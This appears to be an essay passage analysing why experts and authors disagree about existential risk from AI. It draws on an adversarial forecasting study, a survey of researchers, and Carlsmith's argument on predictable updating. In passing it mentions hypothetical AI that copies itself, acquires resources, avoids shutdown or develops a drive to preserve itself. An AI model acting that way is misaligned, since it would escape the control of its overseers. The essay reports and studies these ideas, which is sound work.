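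The skeptics read the main arguments for concern and questioned experts who held them. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarized that person's view, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers turned the best of about 250 ideas into forecasting questions. Participants then estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

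The median skeptic put in 80 hours and raised their estimate from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The median concerned participant put in 31 hours and lowered theirs from 25 percent to 20 percent. The arguments contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to how the public and governments had responded to AI that spring.

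One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That figure is an average over both possible answers, so one of them could still change an individual's estimate a good deal. In the researchers' example of a fairly informative question, a skeptic at 1 percent would rise to 3.4 percent if the event happened and fall to 0.4 percent if it didn't. Marcus raised his estimate by about as much as that skeptic in July 2025, which left him far closer to the skeptics than to the concerned group.

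The two sides hardly disagreed about how capable AI would become, but they disagreed about what would follow. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI. The concerned participants reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

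The researchers' narrow definition of existential catastrophe doesn't explain the split between the groups. They counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a world in which machines ruled a large and prosperous human population forever wouldn't qualify. But the groups also gave very different chances, 1 percent and 32 percent, that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. A better objection is that the institute picked people who already disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers in other fields looked back on their own adversarial collaborations, about 34 percent said their beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they hadn't and 41 percent said it was complicated.

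### The influence of colleagues

Participants on both sides expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants were looking for evidence more than conforming, because when someone whose judgment you trust changes their mind, that person may have learned something.

These authors give little sign of having been influenced by other people's fears about AI. Sejnowski invented a learning method with Hinton in the 1980s but didn't come to share his alarm. Mitchell heard Hofstadter say he was terrified, then wrote a book in which she told readers to stay calm. In 2016 Kaplan dismissed warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates partly because AI wasn't their specialty. Seven years later Hinton and Bengio, two of the most eminent specialists alive, gave similar warnings. Kaplan's verdict on runaway machines stayed the same, so the earlier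 group's lack of expertise can't have mattered much to his argument.

Colleagues did affect what the authors wrote about. Walsh's 2025 essay answers Hinton by name, and Marcus explained his views on AI risk in 2023 because he had shared Hinton's worries and people wondered whether he had changed his mind. An author can respond to a colleague's fear without adopting it, though Walsh did grant that Hinton had a point.

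### What people think intelligence is

Events mostly supply facts, but disagreements about AI may have other sources. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises in such arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Mitchell and Russell differ partly over the definition of intelligence, which no new model could settle. Bostrom's argument for hurrying depends on a moral premise about whose lives count. Kaplan and Hinton agree that the machines have become much more general but disagree on the causal question of whether a general machine without feelings could cause a disaster.

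A survey of AI experts found a similar division. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. But 77 percent of all respondents wanted researchers to worry about it, so the clusters disagree more about what kind of thing AI is than about whether catastrophic risk matters.

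Kaplan fits the tool cluster and Hinton the agent cluster, but two of the main authors, Marcus and Sejnowski, fit neither. Marcus thinks current systems are poor tools that nobody can control. Sejnowski looks forward to machines with agendas and expects people to manage them. The correlations in the survey are modest, so such exceptions are to be expected.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from ignorance of the safety literature. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to think people could always switch AI off. The correlation was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in that answer. The influence could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of their job.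 Reading a short text during the survey, in most cases a warning about AI or other technologies, produced no statistically clear change in respondents' views.

Ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for Mitchell's skepticism. She explained instrumental convergence accurately in 2022 but rejected the conclusion Bostrom draws from it. The skeptics in the forecasting study could also summarize their opponents' arguments well.

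The authors' prior theories explain their reactions better than surprise does. Hofstadter had to credit ChatGPT with ideas under his theory of meaning, while Mitchell, given her view of intelligence, could watch a model win medals and still deny that it was generally intelligent. This explanation is weakened by the fact that an author can change a theory to preserve a verdict. Kaplan replaced his main argument with another and kept the same verdict, so a critic might conclude that he chose the verdict first and the theories afterward. His published words are consistent with that, but equally consistent with his having accepted both arguments all along.

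### Companies and incidents

Marcus cites distrust of companies as a reason more often than any other main author. But long-standing distrust can't explain a change of verdict. In 2019 Walsh wanted governments to regulate technology firms, and in 2023 Mitchell wanted companies to be more open, but both were calm about extinction at the time. Marcus raised his estimate only when he learned something new about a particular firm, first xAI in 2025 and then OpenAI in 2026. Distrust seems to have more effect on which route to catastrophe an author fears than on how much the author fears it. Marcus, Mitchell and Wooldridge all worry about companies that release unreliable systems too soon.

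There is little evidence for the reverse argument, which critics could make, that Kaplan is optimistic because of his career as an entrepreneur. Hinton worked for Google before he gave his warning, and some of the most alarmed people of 2026 worked at Anthropic. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale. Only 18 respondents came from industry, so the difference could easily be chance.

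Incidents had surprisingly little effect. Skeptics in the forecasting study said that demonstrations of harmful power-seeking would be among the things most likely to change their minds. Yet Kaplan treated the break-ins of 2026 as a reason to take cybersecurity seriously and didn't change his view of extinction. Marcus's alarm at OpenAI came at least as much from the company's silence about one incident as from what the machines had done. Walsh and Mitchell can't have been reacting to the break-ins, because they had expressed their worries about agents a year earlier, in 2025.

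### What sells

The book market clearly influences what the authors emphasize, though none of them cites it as a reason for changing a verdict. In an essay for the Big Issue about *The Shortest History of AI*, Walsh named three things that people should worry about: the AI bubble bursting, the effect on jobs, and deepfakes. The publisher's blurb for his next book, *God AI*, opens with "Is it game over for humanity?" The contrast between the two pieces of publicity exaggerates any change in his views, because in February 2025, before either book came out, he had already described how AI might help to make a lethal pathogen. He had much more occasion to dwell on that risk in a book about superintelligence than in a history of the field.

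Readers' demand for alarming predictions can't explain what Marcus and Kaplan wrote. Coxon's warning had an enormous audience in September 2026, and if demand had driven the authors' verdicts, more of them should have turned alarmist then. Marcus instead told readers that week that AI would not kill all humans, and Kaplan called the fear nonsense the next month. They may still have wanted attention, since contradicting a popular alarm can attract readers too.

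### Worry that people could have foreseen

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people became more afraid each time a better model appeared, himself included. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that a person who can foresee becoming more worried should be more worried already. He imagines someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of doom at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Her estimate today should therefore be

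0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If she says 10 percent because GPT-6 doesn't exist yet and she feels no fear, she contradicts herself.

She can still think her estimate will probably rise, but she can't consistently expect it to rise on average. There is an 80 percent chance that it will go up by 8 points and a 20 percent chance that it will fall by 32, so the average change is zero. The chance of her estimate ever doubling should therefore be at most one half, and the chance of it ever growing tenfold at most one tenth. By the same rule, someone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky, who gave 99.5 percent, should see at most a 1 percent chance of ever coming to think survival is as likely as not.

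Carlsmith had broken the rule himself. He once estimated a 5 percent risk of doom by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Those estimates implied a risk of only about 8 percent if such AI arrived, but he realized that he expected to be far more frightened when he faced it than an 8 percent risk would warrant.

He accepts that real surprise can justify a jump in someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose that in 2015 a scientist puts the chance of doom at 1 percent and the chance of anything like ChatGPT by 2022 at only 5 percent. When ChatGPT appears, she can consistently raise her estimate of doom to as much as 20 percent (1 percent divided by 5 percent). If she had given ChatGPT a 50 percent chance, the limit would be 2 percent. Hinton and Hofstadter can answer the charge because both had considered such machines very unlikely to arrive so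 soon. The argument doesn't show that Kaplan or Sejnowski was wrong to stay calm either, since it limits how much more worried a person can expect to become but doesn't determine what a surprise is evidence for.

The criticism that an author should have worried earlier applies better to worries about AI that takes actions. In March 2023, Marcus warned about giving language models access to other software, but Walsh didn't express a similar worry until 2025. If Walsh already expected companies to build agents in 2023, and knew they would trouble him, he should have been troubled then. Mitchell has a better defense, since she didn't think AI would become that autonomous soon.

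Marcus's upward revision in July 2025 is also questionable, because some of it looks like a delayed reaction to familiar facts. Most of the conditions he listed described Elon Musk's power and character, which had largely been public knowledge for years, though Musk's latest remarks and Grok's behavior were new. Carlsmith recognizes this kind of delayed reaction in himself and calls it "oh, duh".

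The argument depends on trusting one's future self. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once the plane is boarding. That person shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk in advance, because the later fear won't be based on evidence. Kaplan could say the same about anyone who panics after a conversation with a chatbot. Whether he would be right depends on the reasons that person gives, and Hinton does give a reason, his comparison of brains and networks.

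### Too few authors, who all kept writing

Six explanations that each either apply or don't can combine in 64 ways, and there are only nine authors to compare, counting Hinton, so some combination was bound to match them all.

The sample is also limited to authors who kept publishing about AI after ChatGPT. Someone who decided in 2023 that his old guide was still correct may have seen no need to write another, and someone who became very frightened may have given up writing guides to work on safety or politics. The sample therefore probably contains too few people at either extreme, and it can't show how common any reaction was.

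Books can lag behind their authors' views. *Taming Silicon Valley* came out ten months before Marcus raised his p(doom), so a reader who relied on it would know only his old view. Sejnowski's last full statement dates from October 2024, before AI agents were widely used, and he may have changed his verdict since then without saying so in print.

The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a panel that will collect experts' predictions of AI progress over time. A similar panel could ask authors each year how likely they think catastrophe is, and how particular events would change their estimates. If one of those events happened, readers could compare each author's predicted change with the actual one.
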